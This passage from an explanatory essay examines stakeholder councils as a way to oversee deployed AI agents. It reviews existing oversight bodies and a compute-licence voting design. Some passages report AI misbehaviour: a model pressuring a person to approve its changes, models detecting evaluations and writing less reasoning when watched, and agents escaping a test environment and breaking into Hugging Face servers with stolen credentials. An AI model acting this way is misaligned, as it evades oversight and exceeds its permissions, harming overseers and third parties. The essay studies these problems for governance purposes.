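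Earlier experiments also found that AI could persuade people, though the size of the effect varied. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Telling a model to argue with information worked best of eight strategies and added 2.26 percentage points to the effect of a plain instruction, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In that paper's own experiment, from August 2025, AI shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, about one and a half times the 0.135 for human persuasion. Views on presidential candidates were harder to change. In a study of more than 2,000 American adults, chatbots moved people's preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by only a couple of points out of 100. One of the researchers told Scientific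 American that this was "not a huge effect".

None of these experiments involved a council. Most participants were taking paid surveys and talked to a model for a few minutes about issues they might never have to decide. Council members have months to consider an issue, colleagues who disagree with them and their own experience of the agent's mistakes, which should make them harder to sway. But they may also see AI-written material at every meeting for years, and nobody has measured how that affects people.

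In all these studies, people had told the models to persuade. The most likely danger for a council is similarly that a deployer would use its agent to argue for lighter rules. That would be an ordinary attempt at capture by the strongest member, but with a cheaper and better advocate. An agent might also try to persuade a council without being told to. AISI (2026) reported that a model in a July 2026 test tried to pressure a real person into approving its changes to some software, although no harm resulted. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) warn in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that people who oversee AI or set policy for it could become targets, but the eight experts they surveyed disagreed widely about which scenarios were riskiest.

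### When a model recognises a test

Inspections are less reliable when the people being inspected know about them in advance. The Kenyan fishers who hid their illegal nets probably relied on a tip-off, but a language model may not need one, because it can often infer from the task itself that someone is testing it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working on a problem. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that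 a monitor was watching. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these changes came faster than the researchers had expected.

A model can suspect a test and carry on exactly as before, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't show how often behaviour changed. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring that. It used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judge model then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

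An agent whose model can distinguish tests from ordinary use could do well in a council's occasional test cases but treat real tenants worse. There might be little harm if the model also classified all ordinary use as a test. Records of ordinary use and complaints from the people affected would be better evidence than test cases, and outsiders would need to choose which records to check.

### Many agents drawing on one resource

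Agents can also deplete a commons they share. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models harvest simulated shared resources, such as a fishing lake, that recovered each month if the group left enough. Most models took too much and the resource collapsed. Even the best model sustained it in only about half of the runs. Groups did better when they could talk to each other. Those rates are probably out of date, because today's models are far more capable. The experiment also tested models in a game rather than companies with money at stake.

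Better models might not solve the problem if their owners want different things. Reid and colleagues list mismanagement of shared resources among the failures that arise when agents work for organisations with conflicting interests. They add that each organisation may see everything its own agents do and still miss the pattern across organisations.

Suppose ten landlords use agents to book the same plumbing firm, which can make 100 visits a week, and their tenants need 90. Each agent holds two spare appointments because this gets urgent repairs done sooner, so together they reserve 20 that nobody may need. That leaves 80 visits for 90 tenants, and ten people wait while plumbers stand idle. Any one landlord's council would see its agent serving tenants well. If the council made that agent give up its two spare appointments, the other nine agents might take them.

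The same limited reach undermined planned grazing in Namibia, and a better-run council at one landlord wouldn't fix it. The plumbing firm could cap advance bookings for everybody, or the landlords could agree on a limit and share their booking records. In principle, such a limit is easier to enforce than a boundary across a pasture, because the firm's booking system can reject requests over the limit.

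### Narrow agents are more like managed resources

People who favour councils can reply that much of this applies to general-purpose agents, which a deployer doesn't have to use. A refund agent might choose among five permitted actions, follow a written procedure and send customers fixed messages. It couldn't read the council's papers or write to the members. Its logs would be short enough to sample, and most of its mistakes would be of a few familiar kinds. The council could then concentrate on restraining the retailer, which is the task the evidence from fisheries and forests covers.

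The reply is strong for agents of that kind. Reid and colleagues describe two nearly opposite designs for agents that deal with strangers. One restricts the agent's tools and goals so tightly that it can do little harm. The other gives it wide freedom and relies on a form of polycentric governance, in which agents check each other's identity and reputation through public registries. Those registries are still immature, and agents may come to shape them. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found signs of AI authorship in 62 per cent of a common type of agent tool, up from 6 per cent a year earlier. A council of customers would have a reasonable chance of understanding the first design but very little chance of supervising the second.

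But a narrow agent may not stay narrow. Limits make it less useful, so the retailer will be tempted to let it offer discounts, then read customers' past emails, then negotiate with suppliers. Each permission may look minor when the council considers it, if the council hears about it at all. The underlying model is often a general one, and the limits placed on it may not hold, which is why Reid and colleagues recommend paying testers to try to break out of them. A council could treat every new permission as a fishery treats a larger net, and require a fresh decision before anyone uses it. It would still need the retailer's logs to check whether anyone had used a permission without that decision.

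## What existing stakeholder bodies over AI systems have been able to do

Companies and governments have set up bodies to oversee AI systems and related technology, though few of these bodies oversee an AI agent. Most of their members are experts or trustees, who may be independent and careful but are not the people the systems affect. Their records are still useful, because nearly all of these bodies have dealt with a company or public agency that ran the system and knew more about it than they did.

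Attempts to involve affected people have mostly stopped at asking for their views. *To be truly participative*, an academic's blog post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a review of 80 participatory AI projects. The review found that the vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide, which is the second step on the five-step scale that fisheries researchers use. Many projects also involved people while a system was being designed but focused much less on involving them once it was running. For an agent, involvement matters more after launch, because its deployer can change it at any time.

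One of the exceptions is in Malawi, where a team from New York University and local partners is building a voice-based system for reporting crises and wants community councils to oversee its data practices, model updates and deployment. The project is an early experiment, but it is closer to a stakeholder council for a working AI system than most of the better-known bodies are. A contributor to the project, who wrote the post, acknowledges that travel, translation and pay for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows, and that an emergency may require action before a community can meet.

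The better-known bodies differ in who picks their members, what those members may see and which of their decisions bind:

| Body | Who picks the members | What they may see | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council (2019) | Google | It never met | Nothing |
| Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon | Products that Axon brought to it | Nothing |
| Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission | The mayor and city council | Reports that departments must file on each surveillance tool | Nothing, but the city council must approve each tool |
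| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, though Meta helped to choose the first members | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Rulings on individual posts |
| German works councils | Employees, by election | Information the employer must provide by law | Joint decisions on technology that can monitor staff |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, though Anthropic's board chose the first ones | Briefings, and notice of certain major steps | Election of four of the seven directors |
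| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | Briefings on safety tests | Orders to halt a release |

### Advice that a company or city can ignore

Google's council lasted nine days. The company announced eight outside members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google's own staff changed the company's mind, and it dissolved the council on 4 April, before the council had met or had a chance to disagree with the company.

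Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board for four years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough, and Axon agreed. The advice was fairly easy to accept because Axon wasn't selling such a camera.

Axon at first went against the board's advice on drones. In May 2022 the board's members voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and on 2 June Axon announced that it would develop such drones to protect schools. Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

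The board's vote had not stopped Axon. The bad publicity from the resignations seems to have worked, but a board can use that only once. Axon then replaced the board with a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list of about 7,000 faces. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on the old board, said he was worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate. Face recognition had improved a good deal since 2019, so there may have been good reasons to reconsider it, but the board that had asked Axon to wait was no longer there to judge them.

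Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission is also advisory, but city departments have to consult it. Under a 2018 ordinance, a department that wants a surveillance tool must first give the commission a report on the tool's likely effects and a draft policy for its use. The commission then has 90 days to make a recommendation. After that, the department can go to the elected city council without one, so the commission can't block a proposal by delaying. The council votes on the proposal, and the department has to report on the tool every year.

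The commission had its clearest successes when the council was already sympathetic. It supported the ban on face recognition that Oakland adopted in 2019, and the city later banned predictive policing software. In 2025 the police wanted a new contract worth about $2 million for cameras that read number plates. The commission would not endorse it, partly because of fears about who else might search the data, but the council approved it that December with some added restrictions.

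The commission lost, but the system may still have worked. Ribot wanted interest groups to answer to elected local bodies, so he would probably have accepted the council having the last word. Residents could also read the proposal and argue about it in public before the vote, which Axon's board had not secured for them. The ordinance guaranteed the commission documents and a place in the timetable, so it didn't depend on anyone's goodwill for either.

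### Binding decisions on narrow questions

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to rule on disputed posts, and the board began taking cases in October 2020. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. When the board recommends a change in policy, Meta only has to consider the recommendation and reply. Meta can't dismiss members over their rulings. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022.

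A case from Cambodia involved both an order and a recommendation from Meta's Oversight Board. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June the board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

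The board's binding power covers very little of what Meta does. In 2021 users sent the board more than a million appeals, and it decided 20 cases, or about one in 50,000. Meta applies some rulings to identical posts, and the board's policy recommendations can have a much wider effect when Meta accepts them, as it often has. But Meta bypassed the board in its largest recent change, in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board complained in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

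If a refund agent wrongly turned away 20 customers every day, a similar arrangement in which a council settled 20 cases a year would correct only one day's mistakes each year. To correct more, the council would need some power over the instructions that cause them.

In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The courts have read the right broadly, to cover any system that could monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. The employer may not introduce such a system without the council's agreement, and a labour court can order the employer to stop using one introduced without it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding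 decision.

Since 2021 the act has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess an AI system, and the employer pays. This helps because many lay members cannot understand a system's documents even when they have a right to see them.

But the right depends on monitoring, and an AI system that doesn't monitor anyone can fall outside it. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they did there, and the council had no right to decide jointly.

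A retailer would probably need the works council's consent to use a refund agent that recorded which clerk handled each disputed case. The council might insist that the records never be used in appraisals. It would have no similar right to protect customers, whose interests may differ from the clerks'. For example, customers would benefit if the retailer had a person check every refusal, but the clerks might reasonably object to the extra work. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, although those that do tend to be large.

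### The power to choose directors

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting a separate body with a public mission choose some or all of the company's directors. Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that earns no money but lets it elect directors, at first one of five, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026, the trust could elect four of seven.

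One of those four seats had been vacant since May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reading of the company's charter, points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the deciding vote in a tie. So for at least five months the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the rest of the board, even if they had all agreed. The trust could have fixed this at any time by filling the seat.

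It is less clear whether the trust can stop anything itself. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions under rules that were then secret. As loops reads the charter, the trust gets advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and presumably acts through the directors it elects. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trust to stay out of daily business.

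Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust a narrower power over the release of a dangerous model. The policy requires reports on the risks of the company's models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, both the board and the trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning roughly that the model adds little to existing danger. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request outside reviews of risk reports and a veto over the choice of reviewer.

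These powers are useful, but they are in a policy that Anthropic often revises. The April changes came in version 3.2, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect ten weeks later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule on who has the final say over a release.

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic defended as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as letting the founders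 overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. If that is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission much better from outside investors than from the founders.

The trust even gives management a small advantage. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

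No serious disagreement between the trust and Anthropic has become public. "The real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly," Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about AI safety, so the episode can't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. It does show that a binding decision can be reversed if the company can't function without the people who reject it. At Google,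 too, the staff had more influence than the outside council.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and can now appoint and remove all its directors. A 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough.

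The memorandum probably makes the committee's power harder to remove than one that exists only in company policy, because a state official is a party to the agreement. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with such a structure "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which should make him less likely to be swayed by profits.

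### What overseers are allowed to know

A body can't object to something it never hears about. When Meta's Oversight Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. It also told the board that cross-check, its special review system for prominent users, affected only a small number of decisions. A few months later, leaked documents showed that the system had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and the board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Despite its large budget and members of international standing, the board needed the leak to learn how widely the system was used.

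Employees are often the only people who can correct a company's account, so it matters a great deal how they are treated when they talk to overseers. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Part of the dispute over the dismissals concerns METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate a serious incident. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

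OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. A letter from the three said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

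Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account of the dismissals is right. A company needs rules about confidential material, and an employee can break them while acting from good motives. A company can also enforce such a rule most strictly when the information is embarrassing. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right about that, oversight has been harmed whether or not the dismissals were justified. An engineer who has read both accounts may decide to share slightly less information with the evaluator.

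German law deals with part of this problem by making it very difficult to dismiss members of a works council. An employer needs a serious reason and either the council's consent or a court's permission. The protection doesn't cover an ordinary employee who passes a document to an outside evaluator. A written list of records that the deployer must hand over, and a named person responsible for sending them, would help an agent's overseers because nobody would have to guess what they may share.

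Secrecy also limits what the public can learn about the overseers. In early October 2026, weeks before Anthropic went public, neither the agreement that governs its trust nor a separate voting agreement was available, according to loops. Aprill made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which has to publish little about how well its governance works.

### Experts and affected people

Anthropic's trustees are not stakeholders in the sense that fishers are. They are selected for their expertise and hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026). As of October 2026, they were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Their lack of a financial stake is meant to keep them honest, whereas fishers sit on fishery councils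 because they have a stake and know from experience when a rule is failing.

Trustees can also go on to work for the company they oversee. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who had joined the trust in January, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that this affected his decisions as a trustee. A waiting period between the two jobs would still be sensible, since trustees who might later want a job at the company have some reason to please it.

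Ribot asked whom decision-makers answer to. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so customers and workers can't vote them out. Meta's users can't remove members of its board either. Oakland's commissioners answer indirectly to voters, through the politicians who appoint them. The works council is the only one of these bodies that answers directly to the people its rules affect, and the only one whose consent a deployer routinely needs.

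Experts are still useful. Someone has to understand a risk report, and Axon's board probably saw problems with face recognition that few members of the public would have spotted. But an expert board that never hears from tenants can easily miss what tenants notice.

### How they do on the three tests

Several of these bodies can make binding decisions, which is the first test of control, but mostly on narrow questions. Meta must remove a post if its Oversight Board rules against it, but doesn't have to change the policy that allowed it. A German employer must negotiate with its works council over software that monitors staff, but not over letting them use a chatbot that doesn't. OpenAI's safety committee has the broadest formal power of these bodies, since it can stop a whole model, but OpenAI's old board found that formal power alone wasn't enough.

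There is very little evidence on the second test, whether these bodies change what they govern. For example, nobody has compared wrongful arrests in cities that have a commission like Oakland's with those in similar cities without one. Meta's board can count the recommendations that Meta adopted, which is more useful than counting meetings but doesn't show how many users were better off. The participatory projects recorded participation but not its effects, like the fisheries that measured attendance but not fish stocks.

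The known bodies have a poor record on the third test, which is keeping control when the strongest party objects. Axon announced its drone against the board's advice, Oakland's council overruled its commission, Meta kept Hun Sen's accounts open, and OpenAI's directors lost their seats. The main exception is the works council, which, like Washington State's salmon tribes, has a right that courts will enforce.

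This record probably understates what these bodies have achieved, because successes that happen in private rarely become news. A fishery official can warn a council early that a plan won't pass, and an ethics board can talk a company out of a product before anyone announces it. Employers may design software differently because they know a works council will see it. Researchers would need the early drafts to find out how often this happens, and most of those belong to the companies.

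## A stakeholder council for a deployed agent, worked through

Existing oversight bodies mostly lose when a deployer objects, because the deployer can keep the system running. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a design that would remove this advantage. The people an agent affects would decide at regular intervals whether to grant it a licence for a fixed amount of computing. When the licence ran out, the agent would stop until they renewed it.

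The paper contains definitions, proofs and a worked example, but no trial with real people. It covers who may run an agent, for how long, at what scale, and who answers for the results, which are questions a council would also face. It does not cover how to train a well-behaved agent. In its design, people take part by spending credits for or against the agent, without meetings, but a council could run the process.

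### How people authorise or stop the agent

Suppose a city uses an agent to decide which neighbourhoods get spare electricity at busy times. An operator checks that each participant is a real and separate person. Each resident holds credits in a special currency, and some may hold more than others, but the agent holds none. In each round, residents spend credits to support the agent if they want it to run, or to stop it if it harms them.

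The operator then gives each side a score:

score = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the amounts that people on that side paid. The formula comes from quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019 as a method of dividing public money among projects. It favours a side with many supporters over one with a few wealthy supporters. One person who pays 100 credits scores 100, while 100 people who pay one credit each score 10,000.

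The agent may run only if it meets three conditions:

- An outside body has certified that it is operating within safe limits.
- The supporters' score reaches a quorum, which applies even if nobody objects.
- The supporters' score exceeds the objectors' score by a set margin. The margin is higher for starting an agent than for keeping one running.

With a single margin, the agent might switch on and off whenever one or two residents changed their minds. Chandra and colleagues describe the gap between the margins for starting and continuing as favouring safety, since a stopped agent needs a comfortable lead to start. But the gap also favours an agent that is already running, because it can continue with a lead too small to have started it.

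If the agent passes, it gets a computing budget:

budget = the smaller of the safety ceiling and an amount that rises with the supporters' lead

If it fails, the budget is zero. A sponsor can increase the amount of computing added by each point of the lead, but neither votes nor money can raise the budget above the ceiling. The operator has to express the budget in something a machine can count, such as running time or the number of tool calls.

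### Five supporters against one objector

In the paper's example, five supporters spend 4 credits each. The square root of 4 is 2, so their roots add up to 10, which is squared to give a score of 100. A single objector spends 36 credits and scores 36. The agent can therefore run if the quorum is at most 100 and the starting margin is at most 64. It would have been stopped if credits were counted instead of scores, because the objector spent 36 and the supporters only 20 in total.

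Suppose the city sets the quorum at 64, the margin for starting at 50 and the margin for continuing at 20. Each point of the lead buys 100 tool calls a week, up to a ceiling of 5,000. Over four weeks the five supporters stay the same, but other residents join the objector:

| Week | Objectors pay | Supporters' score | Objectors' score | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100 | 36 | 64 | Starts with 5,000 calls (6,400 without the ceiling) |
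| 2 | 36 and 4 | 100 | 64 | 36 | Continues with 3,600 calls |
| 3 | 36, 4 and 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Stops |
| 4 | 36 and 4 | 100 | 64 | 36 | Stays off |

The lead is the same in weeks 2 and 4, but the agent runs only in week 2 because it was already on.

Chandra and colleagues use their example to illustrate a theorem that broad support can defeat concentrated wealth. But in their model the credits also represent how much each person gains or loses. The supporters gain 20 in total and the objector loses 36, so the agent does more harm than good, yet it still runs. Four supporters with a combined gain of 16 would also outscore him, by 64 to 36.

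Whether this is a fault depends on why the objector paid so much, which the figure of 36 does not show. If he is rich and mildly annoyed, the formula rightly stops him from buying the result. If he depends on the electricity that the agent gives to other people, the formula lets five neighbours who each gain a little outvote him, even though he is seriously harmed.

This matters because an AI agent's mistakes often fall heavily on a few people. Suppose a refund agent saves 99 customers a dollar's worth of time each but wrongly costs another customer $500. If everyone pays what they have at stake, the 99 supporters together score 9,801 and the harmed customer scores 500. Protection for that customer would have to come from a rule set by the outside body that certifies the agent, or from compensation afterwards.

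The formula works much better against the sort of capture seen at a landing site. In the earlier example, four boat owners would each gain $500 from a rule and 200 crew would each lose $10. If everyone took part, the owners would score 8,000 and the crew 400,000. The crew would still win if only 29 of them took part, but with only ten they would score 1,000 and lose.

Chandra and colleagues prove that the agent runs exactly when a comparison of everyone's true stakes favours it by enough. The proof assumes that people know how much everyone else has at stake, and that objectors turn out in full whenever this would stop the agent, which real objectors often fail to do. Contributions are also public in the model, so a landlord would see if a tenant paid to stop the landlord's agent. On Lake Victoria, crew members were reluctant to stand against their employers for much the same reason. A secret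 vote would protect people in this position, but it wouldn't fit the model, in which people gain by committing early and can see what others have already done.

If the agent doesn't get permission, everyone gets their credits back, and those who contributed early get a larger bonus. This encourages people to contribute early rather than wait to see what others do, but the bonus has to be small. A supporter who values the agent at 4 credits and contributes 2 gains 2 if it runs. If the bonus were 3, he would gain more if the agent didn't run, so he might support it in the hope that it would be denied permission.

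### False identities and borrowed voters

Suppose the objector splits his 36 credits equally among nine false identities, with 4 credits each. The square roots of these amounts add up to 18, so his score rises from 36 to 324 and beats the supporters' 100. An equal split multiplies the score by the number of identities, so even three would have given him 108. Because the rule protects a large group from one rich person, it gives that person a strong reason to pose as a group.

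The paper avoids this problem by assuming that everyone is a verified person, and leaves the checking to another system. A city could probably do the checking, since it already has lists of residents and electricity accounts, but an online service with customers in forty countries would find it far harder.

Identity checks also wouldn't stop the objector from giving 4 credits to each of nine real neighbours and asking them to object. The score would still be 324. Boat owners on Lake Victoria did something similar when they paid other people's registration fees before elections. Chandra and colleagues leave collusion, like false identities, to outside systems. The operator could ban credit transfers, but the objector could still pay the neighbours in cash.

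The deployer can't pay credits in the model, but it has just as much reason to recruit voters. The quorum gives it another reason, because the agent stops if too few people support it.

### The licence and the key

Every round ends with an expiry date, so the agent stops if residents do nothing. Inaction usually leaves the existing rule in force, as it did with the lobster board while the stock declined. The expiry date probably does more to prevent drift than any other feature of the design, and a council could adopt it without the credits or the square roots.

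A chip would enforce the expiry. It would read a signed licence giving the model, the budget and the dates, count what the agent uses, and halt when the budget runs out, all without contacting anyone. Another part of the chip would enforce the safety ceiling even if a signed licence allowed more. Such hardware exists only as a prototype. Until it is common, a deployer could run the same agent on ordinary chips, so compliance would depend on the law rather than the chip.

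Whoever holds the key that signs the licences can start and stop the agent. Chandra and colleagues suggest giving the key to a regulator or an independent escrow agent, or splitting it so that several stakeholder representatives have to sign together. Splitting the key would give a council real power to stop the agent. If the deployer kept it, the council's vote would only be advisory.

Letting a licence expire doesn't undo what the agent has already done. With weekly licences, the refund agent that wrongly turned away 1,800 customers between quarterly meetings would have turned away 140 before the next decision. Shorter rounds would reduce that number further, but residents may soon tire of voting even every week, and a useful agent would then have to stop for lack of a quorum.

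### Which agents would suit it

Chandra and colleagues rate eight kinds of agent on five features. Five of them are below:

| Agent | Known community | Reversible effects | Impact grows with computing | Real disagreement | Checkable results | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City or grid resource allocation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Shared scientific computing or automated lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong |
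| Public services, such as benefits | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Medium |
| A cooperative's commercial agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Medium |
| Content moderation in a community | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Medium |

The agent also has to run repeatedly, and the community needs some standing to authorise it. A general chatbot fits badly because its users form no definite community, its worst-case harm is catastrophic, and the harm doesn't depend much on how much computing it uses. A personal assistant has only one user, so there is nothing for a group to decide. Chandra and colleagues also exclude weapons and anything else with irreversible effects.

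These ratings are judgements, and the one for the grid looks generous. It is easy to reverse a transfer of spare power between car chargers, but not the harm from cutting off a home where someone relies on a ventilator. A city that wanted to use the design would have to bar the agent from controlling power to such homes. A computing budget can't express that kind of limit on what the agent may do.

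The amount of computing an agent uses is generally a fairly crude measure of the harm it does. Each tonne of cod caught leaves a tonne less in the sea, but an agent can send a disastrous message using very little computing. If a council halved a refund agent's computing budget, the agent would process about half as many requests and wrongly refuse the same share of them. A budget works best where harm builds up with use. Elsewhere, a council would have more control if it decided which tools the agent may use.

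A council would work reasonably well for a landlord's repair agent. The landlord knows who the tenants are, most mistakes can be fixed, and anyone can check whether the plumber came. A council would work less well for the refund agent, whose customers change every day and mostly have little reason to vote on the agent again after getting their money.

### Who decides whether the agent did harm

A chip can confirm which model ran, how much computing it used and whether it kept to its permitted tools, but not whether anyone was worse off. The design therefore needs a judge of harm, such as an auditor or a court-like body, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to trust this judge. Other people could challenge a finding and appeal to a slower, more trusted process.

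The judge decides whether the deployer keeps the bond it posts before each round. If the agent runs and the judge finds that it did harm, the bond goes to the people harmed, but only to those who had paid to stop the agent. A harmed resident who was too busy to take part gets nothing, and neither does one who supported the agent. Paying to object is therefore a bit like buying insurance, and the people with the least to spare are the least likely to do it.

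Objecting can also be expensive, because when the agent runs, the design spends everybody's credits, including the objectors', on computing and oversight. In the paper's example, the agent causes the objector a loss of 36, and he also loses the 36 credits he paid to stop it. If he expected his objection to fail, he would have good reason to keep his credits. The paper's main proof treats an unsuccessful objector as no worse off for having paid, which seems to conflict with the paper's own definition of what he receives.

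The judge's job is easiest when the outcome is plain, as in Chandra and colleagues' example of whether the grid stayed up. But the residents would probably argue about other things, such as whether the agent kept sending poorer districts less power. Judging that fairly requires data, a standard of fairness and someone independent enough to apply it. The table rates a grid's results as checkable, which is true of blackouts but much less true of fairness.

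When nobody can check the outcome, the design pays people based on how their forecasts compare with other people's. This can encourage honesty, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares.

### Why a deployer would agree to it

Chandra and colleagues accept that few companies would adopt a system built to take decisions away from them. They describe three ways it could come into use:

- A regulator could require it for certain high-impact agents, much as clinical trials run under independent safety boards.
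- A city, scientific consortium or cooperative could choose it for an agent that serves its own members.
- An AI laboratory could use a simpler version, without the public vote, to approve a risky agent internally.

The cooperative route is the most natural because the people who vote also own the agent, and it is the closest of the three to the groups Ostrom studied. But most of the deployers people worry about are companies, and for them only the first route would give outsiders any power.

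To make the requirement easier to accept, the design caps a deployer's liability at the value of the bond if the agent stays within its licence. Outside the licence, liability is unlimited. The cap makes the requirement more acceptable only if courts would otherwise make deployers pay, as the paper acknowledges. If the bond is too small, a deployer may also run an agent whose expected harm exceeds its earnings. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a deployer that had to pay for all of it would not run the agent. With a bond of $200,000, the deployer expects to lose only $20,000, so it runs the agent.

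Another advantage for the deployer is that, in the paper's sequence, it commits to the quorum and the two margins before voting starts. If it were free to choose a quorum of 1 and margins of zero, a single mild supporter could get its agent approved whenever the objectors didn't vote. A regulator that required the system would need to set those numbers and the bond itself.

Chandra and colleagues also want a vote to stop the agent to trigger a pause and a review instead of an immediate and final shutdown. They think this would be easier for deployers to accept and harder for opponents to abuse. It is a sensible compromise for a grid agent if the agent stays off during the review. If it keeps running, the deployer will have little reason to hurry and could use its lawyers to prolong the review.

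### An agent that sways its own electorate

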